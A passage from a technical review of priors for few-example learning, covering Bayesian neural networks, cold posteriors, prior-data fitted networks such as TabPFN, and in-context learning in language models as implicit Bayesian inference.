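With about five examples of each digit, the full Bayesian calculation did 13 percentage points worse than a single setting of the weights. In the constellation model, by contrast, averaging beat the MAP estimate on small training sets, but that model's prior came from other categories of object. When Wenzel and colleagues reduced the amount of training data, the Bayesian predictions for photographs deteriorated more slowly than those from ordinary training, but the Bayesian predictions for film reviews deteriorated faster.

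Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior with low variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior made Bayesian networks much more robust to noise, though not to every kind of corruption. The method has to identify these directions from the training images, and a single image is not enough to do so.

### Computing the posterior almost exactly

Poor results from a Bayesian neural network could be due to a bad approximation of the posterior, so Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried to compute the posterior as accurately as possible. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they ran three walks on 512 of Google's TPU chips, with 70,248 small steps for each sampled network. This was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, whereas ordinary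 training takes a few hundred.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| One network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Average of 50 ordinary networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference with independent weights | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| A cheaper, less exact MCMC method | 89.3% | 78.8% |

The most careful inference gave the highest accuracy on clean photographs and the lowest on corrupted ones. On heavily pixelated photographs its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network. The dead-pixel analysis explains why cruder methods can be more robust. Many stay close to a MAP estimate, which keeps weights near zero when the data don't constrain them, so their inaccuracy hides a fault in the prior.

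The estimate of the posterior may still have been inexact. The separate walks made similar predictions on most test images but had not fully mixed in the space of weights.

Accurate sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that once training has found a good starting point for each walk, sampling takes about as long as that training did. Older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. In one of the results they list for larger models, sampling 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3 raised its score for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, but also slightly raised its prediction error on English text. They defend Gaussian priors because networks that use them have achieved excellent results, but those results come mostly from large training sets and so provide little evidence about learning from one example.

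### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues found that Bayesian networks often predict better when the posterior is artificially sharpened. They raised it to a power and rescaled it to add up to 1:

sharpened posterior ∝ [P(data | weights) × P(weights)]^(1/T)

T is the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1, and a "cold" posterior has T below 1. If two hypotheses have posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 changes these to 0.98 and 0.02. This is like counting every example ten times while also narrowing the prior. As T approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on the MAP estimate.

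With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior (T = 1) did worse than a single conventionally trained network, but posteriors at temperatures below 0.1 did better than that network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. If the data came from the assumed prior and likelihood, and inference were exact, T = 1 would give the best predictions on average. The cold posterior effect, in which temperatures below 1 give better predictions, therefore indicates that at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

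### What causes the effect

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, partly because random networks drawn from it favoured the same few classes. The effect also grew stronger in larger networks. But changing the variance of the Gaussian prior did not remove the effect, so if the prior is responsible, its width is not the only problem.

A misspecified likelihood is another possible explanation for the cold posterior effect. Curators of image datasets tend to discard ambiguous pictures, so the remaining labels are more reliable than the standard likelihood assumes. Giving each label extra weight would compensate. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this curation explains only part of the effect.

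Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. The copies provide extra information, but the usual calculation counts each image only once, so a lower temperature may be reasonable. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. Later work found that the effect can persist even when the likelihood accounts for augmentation properly.

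The film reviews are harder to explain this way because Wenzel and colleagues did not augment them. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that T = 1 worked best for a network of the same design. But they changed the sampling method and also reduced the prior's variance from 1 to 1/40, so this comparison can't separate the effects of bad inference from those of a bad prior.

Inexact inference can produce the effect by itself. In the two-weight example, w1 and w2 are strongly dependent under the posterior, because an error in one must be offset by an error in the other. Variational inference with independent weights ignores this dependence, so the variance of its prediction for the training input is twice the correct value. With d equal inputs, the variance is about d times the correct value, and lowering the temperature reduces the excess.

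*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets without augmentation, using priors ranging from a Gaussian to the much heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution. The choice of prior made little difference, but the strength of the cold posterior effect depended heavily on the method. The effect was pronounced for variational inference with independent weights and weaker for methods that train several networks while pushing them to differ.

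Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method and temperature before spending time on the shape of the prior. This is good advice for networks trained on tens of thousands of images, but they tested only simple priors that contained nothing learned from earlier tasks. Fortuin and colleagues had found in 2022 that heavy-tailed priors did help when they used a more accurate sampling method, so crude inference may also hide differences between priors.

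The cold posterior effect probably has no single cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with each of the three factors in its title separately. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, meaning that the ordinary posterior does not fit the data closely enough. Underfitting is compatible with all three causes, so it doesn't show which one applies to a particular network.

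### Choosing a temperature with few examples

Adjusting the temperature, or tempering, is the simplest repair. A related method raises only the likelihood to a power η and leaves the prior alone. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, illustrate it with an unknown mean that has a Gaussian prior centred on zero. If the prior and the noise both have variance 1, the estimate after n observations is

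estimate = nη / (1 + nη) × average of the observations

Raising η from 1 to 10 changes the estimate from 50% to 91% of the observed value with one observation, but only from 99.90% to 99.99% with 1,000 observations. Tempering therefore matters most when there is little data. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures improved the performance of agents learning simplified Atari games, where the agents start with very little data.

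Lee, Liu and Nicholls choose the temperature η by checking predictions against held-out data, which a learner with one example doesn't have. The learner could reuse a temperature that worked on earlier tasks, but this relies on those tasks being similar to the new one, as a learned prior does.

Tempering also only partly solves the problem of dead pixels. A temperature of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation of an unconstrained weight to a tenth of its prior value. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that this helped with some kinds of noise but gave little average improvement across all the MNIST corruptions.

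### Priors over functions

Another fix is to put the prior on the network's outputs. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) explains that people usually have prior beliefs about outputs, for example that the outputs vary smoothly or repeat at regular intervals. The modeller chooses a finite set of inputs, called measurement points, and a joint distribution for the function's values there. Training then favours networks whose outputs at those points are probable under that distribution.

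The distribution is usually a Gaussian process, in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, determines how the learner generalises. Suppose every value has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. If the learner observes a value of 10 at one input, without noise, it predicts 8 at the other, with a variance of 0.36. If the correlation is 0.1, it predicts 1, with a variance of 0.99.

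*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses a prior that favours smooth ship movement, and the measurement points have to represent the region that ships typically visit. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) reports that several studies found Gaussian-process priors more robust than weight priors for choosing the next experiment.

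Rochussen and Fortuin object that these priors reduce Bayesian deep learning to an approximation of Gaussian-process inference, and so lose the network's main advantage, its ability to learn its own features. The usual Gaussian priors on weights have a similar problem, because very wide networks that use them also become Gaussian processes. One-shot learning also requires choosing a kernel under which two pictures of the same object are similar. Smoothness is easy to specify, but it doesn't make a side view of a horse similar to a front view.

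### Pretrained weights as a prior

A prior can also come from training the network on another task and using the resulting weights as the prior means. In the example with two weights, suppose the earlier task gives means of 3 and 0 instead of 0 and 0. After the learner sees that the input (1, 1) gives 2, the means become 2.5 and −0.5. Their sum has changed to fit the example, but their difference is still 3. The learner therefore predicts 3 for the input (1, −1), instead of the 0 it would predict with prior means of 0 and 0.

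One example still constrains only one direction, but the other d − 1 now contain the results of earlier learning. If the new task is different, those directions contain errors that one example can't correct.

*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) tested this with two artificial functions that had the same slow wave but different fast ones. A network trained on the first function learned the second with less error than one that started from random weights. The advantage was greatest with 20 or fewer training points. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves that pretrained weights can reduce the number of examples a simple kind of network needs. If the pretrained weights have the correct signs, ordinary training needs about as many examples as a method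 that is given the list of inputs that mattered in the earlier task.

The prior also needs a width, which determines how far a new example can move the weights. *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (2025) starts every weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 to reflect fairly high confidence in the pretrained values. *CLEVER* (Lee, Birr and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the widths from data. Its robot first learns objects from synthetic images, and the approximate posterior from each task becomes the prior for the next. Weights that the earlier images determined precisely have narrow priors, while the others can still change easily.

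Engineers often adapt large pretrained models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some layers. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) sets the width of the prior on this correction so that the spread of the implied outputs around the pretrained model's predictions matches the spread in the data. This avoids having to judge directly which weight values are reasonable.

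Rochussen and Fortuin learn the prior's means and widths from related datasets, which makes the prior hierarchical. With only a few datasets, a flexible prior can fit their peculiarities and generalise badly to the next task. They therefore let the modeller fix the prior on some weights, for example by placing a standard Gaussian on the last layer, and learn it only for the rest.

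## Networks trained on synthetic data to imitate Bayesian inference

A Bayesian neural network needs a posterior over thousands or millions of weights, although the user usually wants only a prediction. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained a network to output the prediction directly. They call it a prior-data fitted network, or PFN, because its training data come from a simulator that samples from the prior. Training repeats four steps a great many times:

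1. Draw a task from the prior, such as a random function from inputs to labels.
2. Draw a small dataset from that task.
3. Hide some of the labels and give the rest of the dataset to a transformer as its input.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights slightly, so that it gives the hidden labels a higher probability.

To use the trained network on a real problem, we give it the labelled examples and a new case, and it returns a probability for each possible label. The weights stay fixed, so this is in-context learning. Müller and colleagues removed the position markers that transformers normally attach to their inputs, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the network's predictions.

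### Why the predictions approach the Bayesian ones

None of these steps applies Bayes' rule, but an example with a coin shows why the result agrees with it. The simulator picks a coin's probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, tosses the coin twice and hides the second result. In a million such games, about 500,000 begin with heads. Coins that favour heads produce more of these games than coins that favour tails, so a second head follows in about 333,000 of them. The network receives the same input, a single head, in all 500,000 games, so it must give the same probability q of a second head every time.

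Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. The average over these games is

loss(q) = −(2/3) × ln q − (1/3) × ln(1 − q)

This is 0.693 when q is 0.5, 0.838 when q is 0.9, and infinite when q is 1. It is lowest, at 0.637, when q is 2/3. That is also the posterior predictive probability for a coin with a uniform prior on its bias. After h heads in n throws, the general formula is

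P(heads next) = ∫ θ^(h+1) (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ / ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

Carnap's equal weights on counts give the same rule, which is why three successes out of three led to 4/5. The network never calculates either integral, but its output approaches their ratio because the simulator produces games in the proportions the integrals describe.

Müller and colleagues prove that, for any prior, the average log loss equals a fixed minimum plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's predictions from the exact ones. In the coin example, a network that answers 0.9 has a loss of 0.838, which exceeds the minimum by its divergence of 0.201. Lowering the loss therefore brings the predictions closer to the Bayesian answer on average. The simulator also generates new data at every step, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

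The method requires only a prior that a computer can sample from, so a PFN can be trained on the output of a complicated simulator. MCMC has to calculate prior times likelihood for any hypothesis it visits, which may be impossible for such a simulator.

### Speed and accuracy

Müller and colleagues first tested PFNs on Gaussian processes, for which exact predictions are available, and the network's output was almost indistinguishable from them. They then put hyperpriors on the process's smoothness, scale and noise, which rules out an exact formula. The PFN came closer to the true predictions than the usual approximations. It was over 200 times faster than choosing a single best value for each of these hyperparameters on every dataset, and at least 1,000 times faster than MCMC. For small Bayesian neural networks, it was as accurate as variational inference and 1,000 times faster, and as accurate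 as MCMC and 10,000 times faster. These speedups exclude training, which took at most a few days on one graphics processor.

Later work extended the method from predictions to posteriors. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to generate samples from the posteriors of several common statistical models, and the samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that transformers matched exact Bayesian predictions less closely when the data had more dimensions or the prior mixed more kinds of task.

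Müller and colleagues also wrote a handwriting simulator in 55 lines of code. Each invented character is a few random straight lines, and each drawing of it shifts them slightly, a crude version of BPL's distinction between types and tokens. They trained a PFN on these drawings and then fine-tuned it on characters from 30 Omniglot alphabets. In tests on the other 20 alphabets, it chose among five characters after seeing five examples of each, and it did about as well as the best earlier method, which was 88.5% accurate. The fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much the simulated drawings contributed.

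### The simulator behind TabPFN

The best-known PFNs predict one column of a table from the others, such as a diagnosis from a patient's test results. TabPFN, now developed by the company Prior Labs, has a prior made of structural causal models, in which each variable is calculated from its direct causes and some random noise. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of synthetic datasets in TabPFN's training at about 130 million. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the simulator for the latest version makes each one:

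1. Choose the overall settings, including the numbers of rows and columns.
2. Draw a random graph of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.
3. Fill in the variables that have no causes. Then work along the arrows, calculating each remaining variable from its causes with a randomly chosen formula.
4. Pick some variables as the visible columns and another as the target.
5. Process the finished table further.

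Suppose the graph has three variables. A is random noise, B is A squared plus noise, and C is "high" or "low" depending on the sum of A and B. The table might have A and C as inputs and B as the target, so the target can be an effect of one input and a cause of another. The network receives only the table, so its predictions have to average over all the graphs and formulas that could have produced the table.

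The designers try to make the synthetic tables as varied as possible while keeping the kinds of structure found in real data. For TabPFN-3 they added new types of graph and formula, tables with spatial structure, rows collected over time, and targets with many classes. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with targets that oscillate rapidly, so the designers improved the wave-like functions in the simulator, and TabPFN-3 predicts such targets well. They also added tasks in which the test rows lie outside the range of the training rows, which taught the network to extrapolate.

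### Results on real tables

TabPFN-3 trained only on synthetic tables, yet the sizes of real table on which the series performs best have grown quickly.

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| TabPFN-3, with fewer rows | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The standard benchmark, TabArena, has 51 real datasets with up to 100,000 rows. In May 2026 TabPFN-3, using a single forward pass, did better on it than any other individual model. It won at least 80% of its comparisons with tuned combinations of decision trees, the long-standing default for tables. It won 56% against AutoGluon 1.5, which combines many models and was tuned for four hours per dataset. A commercial version that does extra computation for each prediction raised these figures to 93% and 69%.

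TabICLv2, the closest rival to TabPFN-3, had led three months earlier. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) credit the network's success to a generator of more diverse synthetic data, changes to the architecture and a better training procedure. Without tuning, TabICLv2 beat a version of TabPFN-2.5 that had been fine-tuned on real data. Prior Labs then adapted TabICLv2's architecture for TabPFN-3, which overtook TabICLv2 on TabArena and on TALENT, a larger collection of about 300 datasets.

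Because both teams changed the architecture along with the simulator, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the prior. An earlier experiment by Müller and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. They trained one PFN on functions from Gaussian processes and another on functions from random neural networks of many sizes and shapes, then tested both on 20 real datasets with 30 labelled rows at a time. Switching the simulator from Gaussian processes to random neural networks improved the PFN's average rank among eight methods from 3.8 to 2.8, moving it ahead of XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, which averaged 3.4. The switch also reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.067 to 0.025.

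Even the small-data test supplied 30 labelled rows, and the largest TabArena datasets have tens of thousands. With only one row, the prediction would depend almost entirely on the simulator, just as the answer of 2/3 after one head depends on the uniform prior. Good results on TabArena are therefore weak evidence that TabPFN's simulator would be a good prior for one-shot learning.

### Changing the prior without retraining

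The prior can be over anything that a program can sample, including languages. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), McCoy and Griffiths use this to model how people learn language quickly. Distilling a prior means training a network on many samples from it, until the network generalises from new samples much as a Bayesian learner would. This lets the researcher write the prior as explicit rules for generating languages, without searching through grammars for each new language.

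After training, however, the prior is fixed in the network's weights, and a user with different expectations would have to retrain the network. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) avoid this in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* by supplying the prior as data. Their network's input starts with datasets from related tasks, followed by the examples of the new task. Replacing the related datasets changes the prior without changing the weights.

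In the main experiments, the network receives 20 related tasks with 50 examples each, and each example has 8 input numbers. Each task has its own 8 coefficients, which determine how the inputs affect the output. Within a group of related tasks, the coefficients follow a bell curve around a shared centre, μ, which varies between −8 and 8 from one group to the next. The network has to infer μ from the related tasks, much as the 2012 model for photographs learned about a new category from related categories.

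The table gives the divergence from exact Bayesian predictions, in thousandths, for tasks with yes-or-no labels and 20 examples of the new task. Lower is better, and the last column covers a case outside the training range. The two comparison methods are hierarchical, so they must also infer μ from the related tasks.

| Method | μ = 0 | μ = 4 | μ = 8 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 20 related datasets | 5.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
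| Network with no related datasets | 12.6 | 14.1 | 37.0 | 62.7 |
| MCMC | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Variational inference | 2.2 | 126.6 | 428.2 | 580.2 |

Within the training range, the network with related datasets performs almost as well as MCMC, although MCMC is given the correct form of the model and the network has to learn it from data. At μ = 10, the network does slightly better. The hyperprior used for MCMC excludes any μ above 8, whereas Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network can extrapolate.

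A network could score well here by mistakenly treating the related examples as further examples of the new task. Zhu and colleagues tested this by comparing the network's predictions with those of a Bayesian model that makes the same mistake. The network's predictions were much closer to the correct ones.

The network is also far faster than MCMC. In a harder experiment, Zhu and colleagues twisted the bell curve of coefficients into a spiral and set μ to 12, again outside the training range. The network reached a divergence of 0.262 in about 6 milliseconds. A short MCMC run reached 0.264 in about 22 minutes, and a run of four and a half hours only lowered the divergence to 0.246.

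### Outside the range of the simulator

The theory behind PFNs does not guarantee these successes at μ = 10 and μ = 12. Suppose the simulator produces only coins with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and a user enters 100 heads in a row. The exact posterior predictive under this prior is 0.594, which is a poor prediction because the prior excludes the true coin. A PFN may not even output 0.594, because the simulator would produce 100 heads in a row only about twice in 10^24 attempts, too rarely for training to correct a bad answer. An unusual dataset can therefore cause two errors, one because the prior is wrong and another because the network no longer imitates Bayesian inference under that prior.

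The second kind of error appeared when Zhu and colleagues trained a network on inputs with up to 10 related datasets and tested it on inputs with more.

| Related datasets | Network's divergence | Divergence of hierarchical MCMC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0064 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.0027 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 |
| 15 (outside training) | 0.029 | 0.0022 |
| 20 (outside training) | 0.032 | 0.0022 |

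Increasing the number of datasets from 10 to 15 made the network's divergence 20 times larger, even though the learner had more information. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of this to the input being far longer than in training. MCMC has no such limit, and its predictions continued to improve slightly.

How far the network can extrapolate also depends on the kind of shift. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues drew the coefficients from distributions with increasingly heavy tails, which produce extreme values more often. A network trained only on light tails still worked for moderately heavy ones. It became inaccurate once the tails were so heavy that the distribution had no finite variance, and so did MCMC with the same restricted hyperprior. Training on a wider range of tails fixed the problem.

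Their test on real data showed a much worse failure. The network had to predict air temperatures in Central Europe from location, elevation and time, with two related datasets from the same area at other times. Adding the related datasets did help when the training data covered all of 2019, lowering the average log loss (which can be negative for continuous quantities) from −2.02 to −2.33. The improvement was just as large on data from 2020.

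Zhu and colleagues then trained the network on the first half of 2019 and tested it on the second half. Without related datasets, the log loss was −0.39 and the average squared error was 0.007. With them, the log loss was 7.13 and the squared error was 1.254, about 180 times larger. The extra prior information made predictions worse, presumably because the network had learned relationships between datasets that held only in winter and spring. Validation would not have caught the problem, because the related datasets had improved the log loss from −1.28 to −2.06 on held-out data from the last two weeks of the training period.

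Besson (2026), in *Per-Bundle Statistical Limits and Learned-Prior Inversion in Multiplexed X-ray Imaging*, shows the same dependence on the training data in a different kind of network. The study considers a medical scanner whose detectors add together X-rays from three sources, which software must then separate. A neural network trained on one patient's anatomy separated new readings from the same patient with less noise than a conventional scan of equal dose would have. Besson attributes this to the learned prior, which amounts to interpolating within one anatomy, and does not count it as a dose saving that would carry over to other patients. The method failed when the prior did not match the data.

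### When the new case changes the prediction rule

Even on data within the simulator's range, a PFN may imitate a different inference from the one its designers intended. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the features of the new case can change what the network infers about the task. Most accounts assume that the network learns about the task from the labelled examples alone, then applies this to the new case.

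Suppose the simulator produces two equally common kinds of task. In the first, 20% of labels are "yes" and a feature is positive for 10% of cases. In the second, 80% of labels are "yes" and the feature is positive for 90% of cases. Within each kind, the feature is independent of the label. If the feature is positive for a new case and there are no labelled examples, the task has probability 0.9 of being the second kind, so the Bayesian probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the feature is negative, it is 0.26. Minimising the log loss trains the network towards these predictions, whereas a learner that ignored the feature would predict 0.5 in both cases.

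The two ways of predicting agree if the prior is separable, meaning that the distribution of the features is independent of the rule that produces the labels. Kobialka and colleagues prove that even simple causal models can violate this condition, because one random graph generates both the features and the labels. Mixing several types of simulator usually violates it too. The original TabPFN was trained on such a mixture, with half its datasets drawn from causal models and half from random neural networks.

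The difference, which they call the predictive gap, disappears for typical cases as labelled examples accumulate, so it matters most when there are few. In an experiment with two labelled examples, a standard PFN learned to use the new case's features almost exactly as the theory predicts. Measuring its error against predictions that ignore those features would have overstated the error by a factor of about 95. The gap can also mislead people who use a PFN to find out which features matter. In the example above, the feature appears to have a strong effect on the label, although it has none in either kind of task.

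Using the new case as evidence is correct if features and labels are related in the same way in real tasks as in the simulated ones. Kobialka and colleagues took advantage of this by training a network that also accepts unlabelled rows. With 16 to 96 labelled rows, adding unlabelled ones raised its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. But if the simulator describes the features badly, the network may settle on a task that explains the features well but predicts the labels badly, and more data does not correct this. They prove that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large, but it is not yet known whether the effect helps or harms the leading PFNs in practice.

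### Rare classes

A difference in class proportions between the labelled rows and the new ones causes a further problem. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, gave TabPFN-2.5 tables in which one of two classes made up 5% to 30% of the labelled rows, then tested it on rows divided equally between the classes. Its accuracy on whichever class it predicted worse averaged 44.6% over 11 datasets.

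Bayes' rule accounts for much of this. Suppose the rare class makes up 10% of the labelled rows, and the features of a new row are four times as probable under the rare class as under the common one. The odds in favour of the rare class are then 4 × 1/9, a probability of 0.31, so a classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 predicts the common class. That prediction is right if the rare class also makes up 10% of the new rows, but it made up half of the test rows, so the correct probability was 0.8.

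A user who expects this shift can easily correct for it by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to the rare class's share of the labelled rows, here 0.1, which cancels the effect of the class proportions. McDowell and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on the worse-predicted class from 44.6% to 72.9% without retraining. Discarding rows from the common class until the classes were equal in size worked about as well (73.7%), but repeating rows from the rare class made the predictions worse.

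### From choosing a prior to building a simulator

Amortisation moves most of the computation for inference to the training stage. The better of Müller and colleagues' two table-predicting PFNs took a little over three hours to train, and then needed 13 seconds for all 20 datasets. XGBoost took 21 hours to tune and fit on the same datasets. Training has since come to require more computation. TabPFN-3's training data came to more than 8 trillion tokens, the small units into which data are divided. Training on this scale is worthwhile for a network that many people will use on many tables, but less so for a single unusual problem.

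The hardness results for belief networks still apply to PFNs. If the simulator encodes a logic formula with 100 variables and only one solution, the output will almost never be true in training, so a PFN isn't trained to infer the inputs from a true output. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no family of neural networks of polynomial size can do such inference accurately for every belief network. PFNs are fast because they learn to be accurate on the datasets that their simulator commonly produces.

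Choosing a prior then means designing a simulator, which makes some kinds of knowledge much easier to express. Few people could write down a probability distribution over all tables, but many could write a program that generates plausible ones. The prior is also easier to test, because the designer can compare simulated tables with real ones. Müller and colleagues adjusted the settings of their simulators on six real datasets that they kept separate from the test, and so estimated part of the prior from related tasks, as a hierarchical model would.

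Some simulators are harder to build because simulating the data doesn't also produce the right answers. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) wanted a network to estimate how far an unmeasured factor could distort the apparent effect of a treatment. The answers needed for training were the largest and smallest possible effects, which they had to compute by optimisation for every training example.

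Designers usually try to make a simulator broad, so that it covers whatever task a user brings. This breadth can make predictions less accurate after one example, but it matters little after many. Suppose half of the simulated coins have probabilities of heads spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the other half have probabilities spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. If a user's coins are all of the first kind, the ideal predicted probability of heads after one head is 0.667, but the mixed prior gives 0.587. One throw cannot distinguish the two kinds, because each produces heads half the time on average. After ten heads in a row, the mixed prior gives 0.910, close to the ideal 0.917, because the data have almost ruled out coins of the second kind.

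## Language models as learners from a few examples

A large language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and nobody writes a prior for it as TabPFN's designers did with their simulator. It can still learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the training text supplies a prior over tasks, which the examples in the prompt then narrow.

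### Working out what kind of text this is

A model that predicts text well has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept. They assume that each training document follows one concept, drawn from a prior, and that the model has learned to predict these documents perfectly. Its predictions must then average over the concepts:

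P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(next word | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt), summed over every concept

This is a posterior predictive distribution. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, determines which concepts have any probability and how much each one has.

A prompt made of examples is an unusual document, however. Real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples can count against the very concept that the examples illustrate. Xie and colleagues proved that learning still succeeds if each example provides enough evidence to outweigh its join. Write θ* for the right concept and θ for a wrong one. The condition is that, for every wrong concept,

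Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_join, summed over the words j of one example

The left-hand side measures how well, on average, the words of an example distinguish the two concepts. The right-hand side bounds the misleading evidence from the abrupt start of each example and from the separator between examples. If the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity.

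Suppose the right concept is "name, then nationality", with a prior of 0.1, and the only alternative is "name, then occupation", with a prior of 0.9. Each example is 10 times as probable under the right concept as under the alternative, but each join is 4 times less probable, so an example with its join multiplies the odds by 2.5. The odds in favour of the right concept start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 1 to 4 after one example, 1.7 to 1 after three and 11 to 1 after five. If each join were 12 times less probable under the right concept, more examples would make that concept less likely. Longer examples help, because a second equally informative word in each would raise the multiplier to 25, and a single example would then put the right concept ahead.

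The theorem does not show how good the answer is after one example. It also assumes that the right concept is among those in the training text and that each concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple process in which an unseen state changes at random from word to word and determines which words are likely.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents generated from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, both learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. The ability disappeared when the corpus contained only one concept, or when its words followed one another at random. It also disappeared when the prompts illustrated five concepts absent from the corpus, as Bayes' rule implies for hypotheses with zero prior probability. However, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey,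 describes transformers that matched the Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function missing from their training.

Some of the results don't fit the theory. A transformer with 16 layers answered 85% of prompts correctly and one with 12 layers 81%, although they predicted ordinary documents from the corpus equally well. If in-context learning depended only on how well a model had learned the training distribution, their accuracy should have been about the same. Changing the order of four examples also changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. In some settings, a model did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because the prompt's format was unlike that of the training documents.

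### A proof for a mixture of tasks

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, proved a version that covers finite numbers of examples. Their network trains on prompts instead of documents. To make each prompt, they choose a type of task from a finite list, such as straight-line or curved relationships, then choose a function of that type and generate noisy examples of it. This is much like the training of a PFN. They then split the network's error into two parts:

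expected squared error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the error that even an exact Bayesian learner makes. For example, suppose the examples leave two tasks equally probable, one with the answer 0 for the new case and the other 10. The Bayesian prediction is 5, and its expected squared error is 25. A network that predicts 7 has an expected squared error of 29, of which 4 is the Bayes gap. More pretraining can remove the 4 but not the 25, which more examples in the prompt can reduce.

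Wakayama and Suzuki proved that the Bayes gap shrinks as the network grows and as it trains on more and longer prompts. They also bounded the posterior variance. It is at most the error of the best possible method for the true type of task, in the worst case, plus a penalty for not knowing the type. The penalty falls exponentially with the number of examples, k. One of its two terms is

5B² × (1 − a)/a × e^(−Dk/2)

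Here a is the prior probability of the true type, B is the largest absolute value a function can take, and D measures how much evidence each example provides against the closest wrong type. If a is 0.01 and D is 2, this term is 182B² after one example and 0.02B² after ten. The variance of a quantity between −B and B cannot exceed B², so in this case the bound is uninformative until the seventh example. A task type that is rare in training needs more examples before the bound becomes informative.

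In practice, a model can identify the type of task more quickly. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2-style transformer on two types of task, and after about three examples it performed nearly as well as a Bayesian learner that already knew the type.

Real language models don't meet several of the assumptions:

- The bound on the Bayes gap applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight. Real transformers learn which parts of the prompt to weight more heavily.
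- The list of task types is finite and fixed. No such list exists for the tasks that people describe in text.
- The examples in a prompt are independent, so their order is irrelevant. Language models learn from ordinary documents, where order usually matters.
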